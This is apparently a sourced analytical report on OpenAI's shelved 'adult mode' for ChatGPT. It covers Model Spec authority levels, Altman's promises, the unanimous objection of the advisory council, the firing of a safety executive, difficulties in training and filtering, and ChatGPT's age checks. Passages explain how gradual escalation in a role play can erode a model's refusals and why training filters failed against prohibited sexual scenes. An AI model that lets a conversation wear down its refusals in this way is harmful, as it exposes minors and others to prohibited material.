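In the February version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first draft. The wording also changed slightly, from "whether" to offer such a mode to "how", which implies that OpenAI would offer one. OpenAI ruled out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported plans for the mode, although OpenAI had only said it was exploring one.

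The exception for creative contexts is confusing because it seems to allow explicit stories, yet OpenAI marked an explicit version of the train story as a violation. OpenAI probably meant the exception for works in which a sexual passage serves some other purpose, not for erotica on request. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that the February changes permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts. That follows the wording of the rule, but the example suggests that ChatGPT was still not supposed to write erotica just because a user asked for it.

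OpenAI also made a less visible change to who could lift the rule. Each instruction in the Model Spec has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. In February the erotica rule was at the top level, then called Platform. In September 2025 OpenAI renamed that level Root and placed it above another level, System. In the version of 27 October, OpenAI (2025) put the rules on hateful content and extremist propaganda at Root, where nothing can override them, but put the erotica rule at System. Users can't override a System rule, but OpenAI can by sending the model an instruction called a system message. OpenAI names age as one reason to treat users differently.

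OpenAI could therefore allow erotica for adults without rewriting the rule. This may have been preparation for adult mode. It would also have helped OpenAI make its rules stricter for teenagers, which it did that December.

The October wording is probably still the rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later updates in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning erotica, though both updates included small edits that the notes don't list. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said the company would stop writing a blog post for every update. The rule could therefore have changed without an announcement, but anyone could find the change by comparing the published versions.

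The October version of the Model Spec came out 13 days after Altman promised that erotica would arrive in December, but OpenAI left its note about exploring erotica unchanged. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually writes the spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior, a range that included a December launch. The unchanged note is a slight sign that OpenAI had not settled the details, unless it planned to use system messages and saw no need to change the text.

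### Altman's posts

Two months before Altman announced the plan, the journalist Cleo Abram asked him for a decision that was best for the world but held his company back. He answered that "we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet" (Roytburg, 2025, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*). He said he was proud of how rarely the company let short-term growth distract it, but admitted that "sometimes we do get tempted" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

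The October plan brought OpenAI closer to something its chief executive had recently been proud to avoid. It did not strictly contradict the interview, though, because written erotica and a sexualised avatar are different products.

In a post on 14 October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of concerns about mental health, and that this had made it less enjoyable. He said the company had since mitigated the serious risks and could therefore relax the limits. ChatGPT would be able to behave more like GPT-4o, an older model whose manner many users had liked. Erotica for verified adults would follow in December, "as we roll out age-gating more fully" (quoted in heise online's *Adult Mode*).

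This was OpenAI's firmest commitment on the subject. Altman specified a month, a type of content and a group of users, and he tied the plan to progress on age checks.

Altman answered his critics the next day. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to the way society treats R-rated films. He said the erotica point had drawn much more attention than he expected, and that he had meant it as just one example of more freedom for adults. OpenAI would still forbid content that harms others, he said, and would treat users in a mental-health crisis differently. For teenagers, it would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. Altman has also said that users wouldn't get sexual content unless they asked for it.

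### Whether the argument holds

Altman's appeal to adult freedom fits OpenAI's general approach. OpenAI wrote in its March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec that the rules users can't override mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority. An explicit story about consenting adults fits none of these categories well, so by OpenAI's own standard the ban needs a special justification. The obvious one is protecting minors, but that reason would be much weaker if OpenAI could reliably tell who was an adult.

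The comparison with films is weaker because a ratings board watches a film before its release, and every audience then sees the same film. Nobody can review a chat before it happens, and a user can steer it somewhere that OpenAI's testers never tried. Altman's proposed barrier was stricter than the one he cited, though, because American cinemas admit under-17s to R-rated films with a parent or guardian.

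Altman's claim about mental health had some basis. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's quicker everyday model, that was meant to recognise distress better and point people to crisis services. Mental health experts guided the changes, according to the release notes. OpenAI had also been passing conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. The notes give one result, that GPT-5 Instant now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. This compares two OpenAI models but doesn't show how often either fails a person in crisis. Altman wrote his post eleven days after the rollout began, which left little time to see how the update worked with real users.

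The October update was meant to help ChatGPT recognise acute distress, but erotica might worsen a different problem, which is users becoming dependent on a chatbot over several months. OpenAI addressed dependence later, in the 27 October version of the Model Spec. It added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. That month OpenAI also set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, partly to define healthy interactions with AI, so it could not yet be very sure that it had dealt with unhealthy ones.

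Altman's promise in October 2025 to bring back the appeal of GPT-4o made it harder for OpenAI to avoid encouraging emotional attachment, which it was writing rules against at the time. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, some users complained that they had lost a friend or a romantic partner, and almost six thousand people signed one petition to keep the model, Nolan reports. OpenAI restored it for a time, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks before Android Authority's find. A warm chatbot doesn't have to make users dependent on it, but OpenAI published no evidence with the announcement that it could build one that didn't.

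Altman had expected fuller age-gating and, with it, erotica in December 2025. On 18 December, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) that it was in the "early stages" of rolling out its age prediction model. OpenAI had not met its own condition, so postponing the launch was consistent with what Altman had said.

The version of ChatGPT for minors also has to work once users have been sorted by age. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, published tests of ChatGPT for Teens. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the guardrails did not work as OpenAI had promised. Altman's case for giving adults more freedom relied on OpenAI's ability to protect teenagers, and the tests are evidence against that ability. However, ChatGPT for Teens did not exist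 when he wrote his posts, and guardrails can fail even when the age check has worked.

### Cuban's objection and the experts' doubts

In his best-known reply to Altman, Mark Cuban predicted, "This is going to backfire. Hard." He argued that no parent would trust OpenAI's age gate and that parents would move their children to other chatbots. Roytburg adds that school districts might block ChatGPT without first testing its safety features.

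Cuban's forecast depends on what parents believe, and OpenAI could lose customers who didn't trust the age gate even if it kept out nearly every minor. Altman's comparison with R-rated films supports giving adults access, but it doesn't address Cuban's doubt that parents would trust the gate. The weaker part of Cuban's argument is his assumption that parents would see the alternatives as safer, since Grok had introduced a highly sexualised anime companion called Ani earlier that year. But a worried parent could have chosen a chatbot with no adult mode, and schools certainly could have. Cuban's forecast remains untested because OpenAI never launched the mode.

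Cuban later said that his point was "not about porn". He was more worried that children would form relationships with a chatbot without their parents knowing, and that these could become very personal. A ban on erotica would not prevent that, so this part of his objection already applied to ChatGPT without an adult mode. OpenAI's August 2026 rules for teenagers, which bar ChatGPT from using romantic language or encouraging emotional dependence, address it more directly than any decision about adult mode could.

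He also wrote that the plan might psychologically damage young adults, because nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots could be. An age gate would not protect them, since it would let a 19-year-old in. Altman's general promise to respond appropriately to users in crisis covers only the most serious cases.

Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was less hostile than Cuban. She told Nolan that OpenAI had seen strong demand and was "between a bit of a rock and a hard place". In her view, erotic content was part of a wider emotional engagement with chatbots, and OpenAI might be trying to keep its existing users while attracting others from specialised companion services such as Replika. She also thought the very public announcement might be a signal to users who had been asking for such features. Ji was speaking as an outsider,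 but her interpretation fits Altman's post, which promised both erotica and the manner of GPT-4o.

Nolan also cites Jenny Kim, a lawyer at Boies Schiller Flexner, who told the BBC that OpenAI was "using people like guinea pigs". Kim asked how the company would keep children away from adult material.

On the question of children, OpenAI told Fortune that its planned age prediction would default to the under-18 version when a user's age was uncertain. That is sensible for doubtful cases, but it does not cover a minor whom the system classifies as an adult with high confidence, unless everyone who wants erotica has to prove their age. OpenAI also said the plan built on the latest Model Spec and kept the ban on harmful uses such as deepfakes.

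None of this addressed Kim's remark about guinea pigs, which was about experimenting on users, including adults. Five months later, OpenAI partly conceded the point by concluding that it needed research on the effects before it could decide on a launch.

### The official reasons for the delays

OpenAI gave a different reason each time it postponed the plan. When Fidji Simo moved the date in December 2025, she gave unfinished age prediction as the reason. This was the most straightforward of the three explanations because it matched the condition in Altman's post and OpenAI's description of the rollout a week later. Built In reported the new date as settled, though the plan had already slipped once over unfinished age checks and could easily slip again.

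By March, OpenAI's age-related reason for the delay largely no longer applied, since the company had begun its general rollout of age prediction in January. It now said it had more important work to do. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* also quotes it as saying that "getting the experience right will take more time". Adult mode might have been nearly ready if other work was the only obstacle, but the second explanation implies a problem with the product itself, which OpenAI did not specify.

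OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March and updated GPT-5.3 Instant twice that month, partly to improve its conversational tone. The release notes show new models or updates in most months, so the March releases do little to explain why adult mode in particular had to wait.

When OpenAI shelved adult mode in late March, it gave a different kind of reason, saying it first wanted long-term research on explicit chats and attachment. People inside the company gave reporters further reasons, but the official one is substantial enough to consider on its own. It was more cautious than Altman's position in October, and better. He had treated mental-health risks as mostly dealt with, while the company now treated attachment as an open question.

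The need for long-term research could also justify a delay for years. OpenAI could finish rolling out an age check and say so, but it can always extend the research, and a finding would settle the matter only if the company had decided how much harm it would accept. OpenAI can learn something from people who already use ChatGPT or other chatbots romantically, but to measure how its own adult mode affects people, it would have to give the mode to some of them. Kim's complaint about guinea pigs would then apply to the research as well, though volunteers in a properly supervised study would at least know that they were taking part.

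OpenAI's release notes from April to August 2026 cover new and retired models and the August changes to the Model Spec. They contain no findings about explicit chats, but companies don't usually publish studies in release notes.

### The settings adults have now

Adults can currently make ChatGPT's content stricter than usual by turning on "Reduce sensitive content" under Safety in the settings menu, but no setting makes it sexually explicit. A change may not take effect immediately, and sometimes it applies only to new conversations. If an employer or school provides the account, its administrator may control the setting.

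OpenAI says on its help page that the switch adds safeguards and does not create a separate mode. A parent with a linked account can turn the setting off for a teenager, but the other teen protections stay in place. The setting turns off automatically when a user leaves the teen version at 18, though the user can turn it back on.

Adults can also use the Personalization menu to choose ChatGPT's basic style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. These options could make ChatGPT sound more affectionate, but they don't lift the rule on erotica, which users have no authority to override.

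The existing rules also help narrow down what "spicier" might have meant in the app strings. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, ChatGPT avoids swearing only by default, and a user can override this just by asking it to talk like a realistic pirate. OpenAI's preferred answer to the train request is a steamy but not graphic story. So adults should already get swearing and mild erotic tension without turning on a setting. ChatGPT can be more cautious than the document requires, as DreamGen's wedding-party test suggests, so Naughty chats may have been partly meant to make it less cautious. But these rules and the age limit make it more likely that the setting was meant to permit explicit sexual writing.

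## What people inside OpenAI told reporters

OpenAI's public explanations left out most of the argument within the company. The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times both reported on that argument in March 2026, relying largely on anonymous sources. The Journal's report came after the second delay, when a launch still seemed likely, and the Financial Times's came when OpenAI shelved the plan.

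Both investigations include official statements as well as anonymous accounts. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal what adult mode would produce, and a spokesperson confirmed to the Financial Times that the erotic model was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026). Some outlets made this sound more final than it was. Engadget wrote that OpenAI had "abandoned" the chatbot, and Thurrott's headline, *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, sounds about as final.

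The claims about what led to the decision have weaker support. In a summary for Reuters, Sriram attributes the Financial Times story to "people familiar with the matter", a phrase that can cover an executive, an engineer, an investor or someone who heard about events second-hand. Two such people described the trouble with training the model, and two, possibly the same two, described investors' doubts.

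### The January meeting

The Journal reported on OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of eight researchers and other specialists. OpenAI set up the council in October 2025 after a backlash over the first known suicide of a minor linked to ChatGPT, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch*, a summary of an Ars Technica article.

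In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on its progress with adult mode, and every member objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* describes a vote, while Engadget mentions only a unanimous warning. A formal vote would not have changed much, because OpenAI had already told the members it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

The council argued that minors would find ways into the adult mode, and some almost certainly would. The Journal's sources said that OpenAI's age prediction had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI answered that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. This concedes that some minors would get in but disputes how much it matters, which depends partly on what they could find anyway. A determined 16-year-old can already read erotica online,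 though it isn't interactive and doesn't usually come from the app they use for homework.

The council also argued that AI-written erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. This claim is harder to judge because nobody had yet used the adult mode, so the members had to reason from how people used ordinary chatbots. One member cited users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

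The worry behind that phrase seems to be more about attachment than sex. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a lover may turn to it in a crisis instead of to another person, and may take a bad reply more seriously. The users in those cases, however, had become attached without any adult mode. Their deaths are a reason to worry about attachment, but they don't show how much erotica would add to it.

Briefly reported that one expert warned of this outcome if OpenAI did not make major updates to ChatGPT. The Decoder's headline omits that condition and attributes the phrase to the advisers as a group. Briefly also reported that the council had no expert in suicide prevention. This makes the warning slightly less authoritative, but it reflects worse on OpenAI, which picked the members.

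OpenAI does seem to have kept building the feature after its advisers unanimously opposed it. The app code independently supports this part of the Journal's account, since the "Naughty chats" strings probably entered the Android app in the second half of February, some weeks after the meeting.

### What staff feared

The Decoder reports that Altman gave employees no warning of his October post, and that it caused frustration because OpenAI had introduced its well-being council only hours earlier. Tangermann writes in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* that executives were also surprised, and concludes that this ruled out an early launch. The conclusion is his own, but it is plausible, because if the people who had to build the mode learned of the December date from X, the date can't have come from their schedule.

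Altman also suggested that erotica would help growth and revenue, according to the Journal. In public he had defended the plan as a matter of adult freedom. He could sincerely have held both views. But employees had warned that some people might use the mode compulsively, and the commercial motive makes that worry more pressing, because a company looking at its usage figures can mistake compulsive use for success.

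Staff also feared that conversations would drift towards more extreme content. A chatbot uses the conversation so far as context for its next reply, so each slightly stronger scene can make the user more likely to request a stronger one and the model more likely to write it. After an hour of role play, the model may therefore produce content that it would have refused if asked for it directly at the start.

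People inside OpenAI also worried that sexual chats would crowd out friendships and relationships with people. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that ChatGPT would encourage users to seek real-world relationships. This measure is reasonable but probably weak, since the advice would come from the same chatbot that was offering an easier alternative.

These were forecasts by people who knew the product. The press accounts contain no trial results or figures, so they are good evidence that employees were worried but much weaker evidence that the harms would have followed.

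Engadget reports that a senior employee left OpenAI over the planned adult mode and told the Financial Times, "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family". Other employees questioned whether the work suited OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). They found it hard to see how explicit chats would help fulfill the company's charter, which commits it to building artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) for the benefit of humanity.

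### A text-only design

The Journal reported that adult mode would have launched with text alone. The word "language" in the app code's description of Naughty chats could have included ChatGPT's spoken replies, but if the setting was part of adult mode, the Journal's report rules them out at launch.

Tangermann presents the text-only restriction as a way to keep non-consensual sexual images off ChatGPT, since a text-only mode could not produce them. Users of xAI's Grok had been making such images of real people, and three teenagers sued xAI over sexual images of children on the day his article appeared. Leaving out voice must have had some other purpose, which the coverage doesn't give. OpenAI may have done it as a concession to the worry about attachment, since a flirting voice probably feels more like a partner than text does.

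The spokeswoman's distinction between smut and pornography resembles OpenAI's position two years earlier. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, OpenAI told Mashable when it published the first Model Spec in 2024 that it had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography". If pornography means pictures and video, the text-only design was consistent with that statement.

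Limiting adult mode to text avoided the problem that had embarrassed xAI, but it addressed almost none of the objections from OpenAI's own advisers. Hardly any of the council's or the staff's objections were about pictures. Users could still become dependent on a text-only chatbot, and minors who got past the age check could still read the adult content.

### Why the model was hard to train

Both newspapers reported that OpenAI struggled to build a model that would write permitted erotica without also producing prohibited material. The difficulty comes from how chatbots learn to refuse.

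A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, which usually includes some sexual material. Its developers then train it on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies, and most of its tendency to refuse comes from this later stage. The model learns a general pattern of refusing rather than checking requests against a list of banned topics, and ChatGPT learned to avoid nearly all explicit sexual content.

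For adult mode, OpenAI needed models that had learned to avoid sexual content to write it for some requests but not others. According to The Next Web, engineers found it harder than expected to get the models to write it reliably. When the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality.

The accounts don't explain why. The added data may have contained such scenes, as large collections of online erotica tend to. Or the models may have learned to refuse sex as one broad category, so that training them to accept ordinary sex scenes also made them less likely to refuse the rest. Cleaning the data would fix much of the problem in the first case but not in the second, where the model would need many new examples of which scenes to accept and which to refuse.

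OpenAI could also try to catch forbidden scenes with a filter, often a separate model that checks a reply before the user sees it. As long as ChatGPT refused all explicit writing, a filter only had to recognise that a passage was explicit. In adult mode, it would have to allow most explicit passages and block those involving a child, an animal, a close relative or someone who had not consented. A permitted scene and a forbidden one could be worded almost identically and differ only in a character's age, which the user might have mentioned forty messages earlier or only implied.

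If such a filter is strict, it keeps interrupting stories about consenting adults, and users complain that the adult mode doesn't work. Loosening it lets through some of what OpenAI most wanted to block, and ChatGPT has so many users that even a rare failure would happen often. The Next Web reports that the illegal scenarios "proved difficult to filter out".

"Illegal" here describes the acts. Whether a written story about them breaks the law depends on the country and the story, so The Next Web overstates slightly when it describes the task as making a chatbot talk dirty "without breaking the law". OpenAI had its own reason to block such stories. Its Model Spec had barred depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex since February 2025, and the company intended to keep that rule for adults too.

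The Financial Times' sources mentioned bestiality and incest, while the Journal reported trouble blocking non-consensual scenes and child sexual abuse material. Both papers describe the same problem with different examples, which makes this one of the better-supported claims in the inside accounts, although the same people could have spoken to both. The Next Web's conclusion that the feature was "resistant to being built safely" is too strong. Its sources described a hard problem that OpenAI had not solved in about five months, which is not a long time.

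OpenAI had faced this problem before. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the company Latitude, ran on OpenAI's models. A 2021 WIRED article reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes players who complained that the game brought up sexual themes unprompted. When one group tried to travel by mounting a dragon, the game interpreted "mounting" sexually. From the game's early months, players also noticed that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode" that removed suggestions containing certain words, but it did not catch everything.

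Steven Adler used to lead product safety at OpenAI. In 2021 his team found that people were using GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's models, for erotic and sometimes disturbing writing. "An uncomfortable amount of this traffic was devolving into all sorts of sexual fantasies", he told WIRED, as quoted in GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content*.

GPT-3 had far less safety training than the models of 2026, so these episodes can't show how adult mode would have behaved. They do make the anonymous accounts more believable, because a model without strong refusals had produced this kind of material before and a word filter had failed to stop it.

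Adler left OpenAI before Altman announced the plan, so he did not witness the work on adult mode, and his argument against it in The New York Times' *Moral hazard* does not depend on inside knowledge. He wrote that harm to users' mental health is visible and measurable, while some future dangers, such as AI systems that deceive people, are not. He argued that a company that wants the public to trust it with the harder problems should first show that it can manage the easier ones.

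### What investors objected to

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people told the Financial Times. They preferred a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding assistants and change how businesses work.

The objection is financial and conflicts with Altman's reported view that erotica would boost growth. Both could be right. There is clearly a market for sexual chatbots, and an adult mode might have brought in subscribers or kept existing ones from leaving. But The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion. Investors in a company that large would hardly notice revenue that would make a start-up rich, but a scandal could affect the whole company.

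Engadget reports that the uproar over Grok's fake nudes of real people, including children, increased investors' concern. The products are a poor comparison, since adult mode would not have made images, but the uproar is a better guide to how the public might react, because one leaked chat between ChatGPT and a 14-year-old could have done similar damage. In the week of the decision, OpenAI also listed lawsuits over users' deaths among the top risks to its business in a financial document for investors.

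The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection "may have been the decisive" one, but that is the site's own guess. The quoted sources said only that some investors had asked the question, not that they had demanded an answer or threatened to withhold money.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Before its March investigation, the Journal had reported that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who opposed adult mode. Her team wrote the rules and safeguards for how people may use OpenAI's products. The Currency, an Irish business site that carries the Journal's text, reports that OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company told her it was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

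Before OpenAI fired her, the safety executive had told colleagues that she opposed adult mode, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. She also thought that OpenAI's safeguards against child-exploitation content were too weak, and doubted that the company could keep adult material away from teenagers. OpenAI said that she had made "valuable contributions" and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised at the company.

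Beiermeister's denial and OpenAI's statement are on the record. The claim that she opposed the mode comes from anonymous sources, as Gizmodo notes, though OpenAI comes close to acknowledging in its statement that she had raised issues of some kind.

Landymore calls the affair "shady", notes that Beiermeister had started a mentorship programme for women at OpenAI in early 2025, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. The Journal's sources described the programme as small groups discussing career strategies. Landymore gives no evidence connecting it with the complaint against Beiermeister.

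The timing looks bad because an executive responsible for product rules opposed a project the chief executive had publicly promised, and she was fired while the company was working on it. But opposition to adult mode seems to have been common among people concerned with safety at OpenAI. The entire well-being council objected to it that same month. If most people in such roles opposed the plan, a safety executive fired that winter for any reason would probably have opposed it too.

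OpenAI's denial doesn't help much either, because the company would have issued one whether or not it was true. The date of the complaint would be more informative, since retaliation is more likely if the complaint came soon after Beiermeister's objections than if it came before them. The coverage gives no date and describes no investigation, so it doesn't support either conclusion about why she was fired.

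Her objections are relevant to adult mode whatever the reason for her dismissal. If the Journal's sources are right, a vice president in charge of safeguards doubted that OpenAI could protect teenagers before the council met. She is evidently not the senior employee who spoke to the Financial Times, since Engadget refers to that person as "he".

### How the inside accounts compare with the official reasons

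Anonymous insiders are usually more reliable about events than about motives. Eight council members and some OpenAI staff knew how the January briefing had gone, so any of them could easily have contradicted a false report that the opposition was unanimous. Only a few executives know why they shelved the plan, and the people who talk to reporters may not be among them. People who dislike a project also have more reason to talk. Hardly anyone in the coverage defends adult mode except Altman and the company's spokespeople, though presumably someone at OpenAI was working on it willingly.

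The insiders and the company roughly agree on the reason for the delay in December 2025. OpenAI said age prediction was not ready, and the error rate given to the Journal suggests the same.

The accounts differ more on the delay in early March. OpenAI said then that other work mattered to more users and, according to The Decoder, acknowledged that internal concerns and technical challenges were also factors. It still said adult mode was coming and did not admit to any doubt about whether to offer it at all. Business Today, citing the Financial Times, reports that people inside the company had been debating whether to scrap the feature entirely.

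Even people inside OpenAI may not have known how soon the company would shelve adult mode. Tangermann, citing the Journal, wrote in March that OpenAI hoped to launch it in about a month, but the company shelved it later that month.

OpenAI then gave two reasons for shelving the plan, according to Engadget. It saw too little "empirical evidence" on the effects of erotic chats and attachment, and it wanted to drop "side quests" and concentrate on core tools such as coding assistants. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) also describes the decision as part of a retreat from projects that executives considered peripheral.

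OpenAI's call for research closely resembles what the council had said in January, when the company was determined to proceed anyway, and its wish to focus resembles what the investors had said. OpenAI did not mention the training problem in either reason, though it had acknowledged technical challenges earlier in the month.

The insiders therefore mostly add to the official reasons and rarely contradict them. Their accounts are less helpful in showing which objection was decisive. The council had given its warning, and many staff were uneasy, by January at the latest, but OpenAI had carried on. The company's wider strategy then changed in late March. It closed Sora in the same week, although the objection about a "sexy suicide coach" did not apply to Sora. This makes OpenAI's explanation about cutting side quests more believable than official explanations often are, and suggests that the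 other objections made adult mode an easy project to cut. The change in strategy doesn't explain why OpenAI also said that it needed long-term research before deciding whether to revive the mode. On that point, the company had come to agree with its advisers, or at least found their view useful.

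## How ChatGPT checks age and what the law requires

OpenAI's well-being council expected minors to find a way into adult mode, which made the age check important. OpenAI never published a design for that check, but it has described how ChatGPT already separates adults from minors, and adult mode would probably have reused parts of that system.

### From birth date to selfie

ChatGPT first asks for a user's date of birth at sign-up. Anyone who enters a date that makes them under 18 automatically gets the protections for minors. Because users can easily enter a false date, OpenAI also runs age prediction, which can override the date entered. For example, a user who claims to be 30 can still be placed in ChatGPT for Teens.

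OpenAI says on its help page that, besides how long an account has existed and the hours it is used, the prediction model may look at the general topics a user talks about and how they use the account. OpenAI doesn't give the weight of each signal or the score at which an account counts as a minor's. An account used for algebra homework questions every weekday evening presumably looks like a minor's, but it could belong to a parent who is helping.

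Until late 2027, no ChatGPT account will be old enough to show by its age alone that the owner is an adult. OpenAI's minimum age is 13 and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a child who joined at 13 on the first day is now 17.

The trade publication Biometric Update criticised OpenAI's wording in *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*. The article notes that the industry already calls guessing age from behaviour "age inference". It also complains that OpenAI called the Persona check "fast" and "simple" without using plain labels such as "biometrics". The second complaint is fair, because a user could read the January announcement and not realise that software would analyse their face.

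OpenAI's rule of defaulting to the safer version when in doubt most affects adults the model has little information about, such as people with new accounts. OpenAI hasn't explained how much an adult must use ChatGPT before the company trusts their stated birth date.

An adult placed in the teen version can appeal by choosing "Verify age" in the account settings and completing a check with Persona. If Persona asks for both a selfie and an identity document, it compares the selfie with the photo on the document. Users may cover the document's number, but the name, photo and date of birth must be visible.

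Persona then reports the result to OpenAI without sharing the picture. If the check succeeds, OpenAI turns off the teen protections and stops running age prediction on that account. If it fails, the protections may stay on, and a user who fails too many times has to contact support.

A selfie is weaker evidence of age than a passport because Persona's software estimates age from the face. Selfie verification is therefore still a guess, although it uses different evidence from the first one.

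### What changed between January and November 2026

In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would "always" have a way to confirm their age. By mid-November the help page said that the availability of verification varied by account. Someone whom an updated prediction has moved out of the adult version can still verify at any time, but other users have to check whether the option is open to them. Accounts that OpenAI already treats as adult don't get it at all. (A fault in the mobile apps was showing the button to some people who couldn't use it.)

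OpenAI says that users who don't want it to predict their age can verify it with Persona instead, if their settings allow it. But adults whom the model has correctly classified as adults normally can't do this, so OpenAI can still predict their age.

Conversation topics appear in the November list of signals but not in the January announcement. OpenAI may have added the signal later or described the system more fully. OpenAI also warns on the November page that predictions can change. If a new prediction moves an adult's account into the teen version, the user gets an email and a prompt to verify.

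By November the teen version also had no advertising. This gives OpenAI a small financial reason to classify users of uncertain age as adults, though a scandal over one misclassified child could cost it far more than the lost ad revenue.

The rules became stricter in Italy, where the data protection authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly because it had no age check. When age prediction launched, Italian users had 60 days from OpenAI's prompt to verify their age or lose certain features. By early December, OpenAI was explaining how to recover accounts it had deactivated because their owners missed the deadline.

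Recovering access can take two checks. The first is through Stripe, a payments company that also checks identities, and it restores access without changing the user's age status. An adult who then wants to leave the teen version has to verify again with Persona. OpenAI says on a separate help page about the Stripe check that it deletes the identity document data immediately afterward.

### Two possible gates

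OpenAI could have controlled access to Naughty chats in two ways. With a prediction gate, anyone ChatGPT treated as an adult could have turned the setting on, and only users in the teen version would have needed to pass a Persona check. With a verification gate, every user would have had to pass the check first, including those ChatGPT already treated as adults.

| | Prediction gate | Verification gate |
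|---|---|---|
| What most adults would do | Turn on the setting | Take a selfie or photograph a document, then turn on the setting |
| New data about most adults | None | A face or document for Persona, a birth date or age estimate for OpenAI |
| Likeliest way in for a minor | The model mistakes them for an adult | They use an adult's verified account or fool the check |

The age notice that Android Authority found suggests a verification gate, since OpenAI usually calls the Persona check "verification". But the notice would also fit a prediction gate if ChatGPT showed it only to people in the teen version who tried to open the setting.

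However, Fidji Simo blamed the first delay on unfinished age prediction, as Peters reported. That delay makes much more sense if OpenAI planned to use predicted age to decide who got access than if it planned to make everyone verify their age. With universal verification, a prediction error would hardly have mattered, because a misclassified 15-year-old would still have had to get past Persona.

OpenAI may have changed its plan between December and February, perhaps because its advisers objected in January. That would explain why the evidence conflicts, but nobody has reported such a change. The strings are more recent than Simo's remark and closer to what users would have seen, so they make the verification gate somewhat more likely.

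The prediction gate would have placed almost no extra burden on adults, because OpenAI analyses their accounts anyway. Its weakness is that the model can confidently classify a minor as an adult. The next section covers how often that happens.

The age check would have taken most people a few minutes, but the loss of privacy is a bigger drawback. Few adults have any other reason to verify their age, so completing the check would have suggested an interest in sexual chats. Persona wouldn't necessarily have learned the reason, but OpenAI would have, and it would have held that information along with the user's date of birth and conversations.

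Persona checks a person's age once, and OpenAI then stops predicting the age of whoever uses the account. OpenAI would therefore treat a teenager on a parent's verified account as an adult indefinitely. It could have narrowed this gap by continuing to predict age on accounts with Naughty chats turned on, but it would have had to drop the privacy benefit it now offers people who verify.

### What Persona keeps

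Discussions of Persona mention three retention periods. One is the seven days that OpenAI promises for ChatGPT's age checks. The other two come from emails that Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, sent to the security researcher vmfunc, who published them in *the watchers, pt. 2* (2026). Song wrote that Persona lets its customers keep data for at most three years and that OpenAI's policy was one year. He added that Persona schedules deletion of age-verification data immediately after the check.

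The seven days and the immediate scheduling are compatible if deletion takes a few days to complete. The longer periods seem to concern other checks. OpenAI also uses Persona to verify organisations that want certain developer tools, and a user of its developer forum complained about the three-year limit for those checks in *We need to talk about org verification*. The same user noted that Persona's software lets a business customer retrieve a person's identity document. OpenAI says it doesn't receive the documents from ChatGPT age checks, but this appears to depend on how it uses the software.

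### The exposed code

On 16 February 2026, ten days before Android Authority's find, vmfunc and two other researchers reported that Persona had left source maps on a public test server. Source maps let a programmer read the compressed code that a website sends to a browser. The researchers had not needed to break in, and they wrote that the whole architecture was "just on the doorstep", according to Fortune (2026). They found 2,456 files, which described 269 possible checks, including facial comparisons with watchlists and with politically exposed persons (politicians and other holders of public office).

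Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), replied in *Post-incident review* that the server held no customer data or passwords and that any visitor's browser already downloads the same code in compressed form. Persona took the server offline 24 minutes after its security team heard of the report. Harris also admitted that the company's policy on source maps had been unclear and that its engineers had thought too little about how the exposure would look to outsiders.

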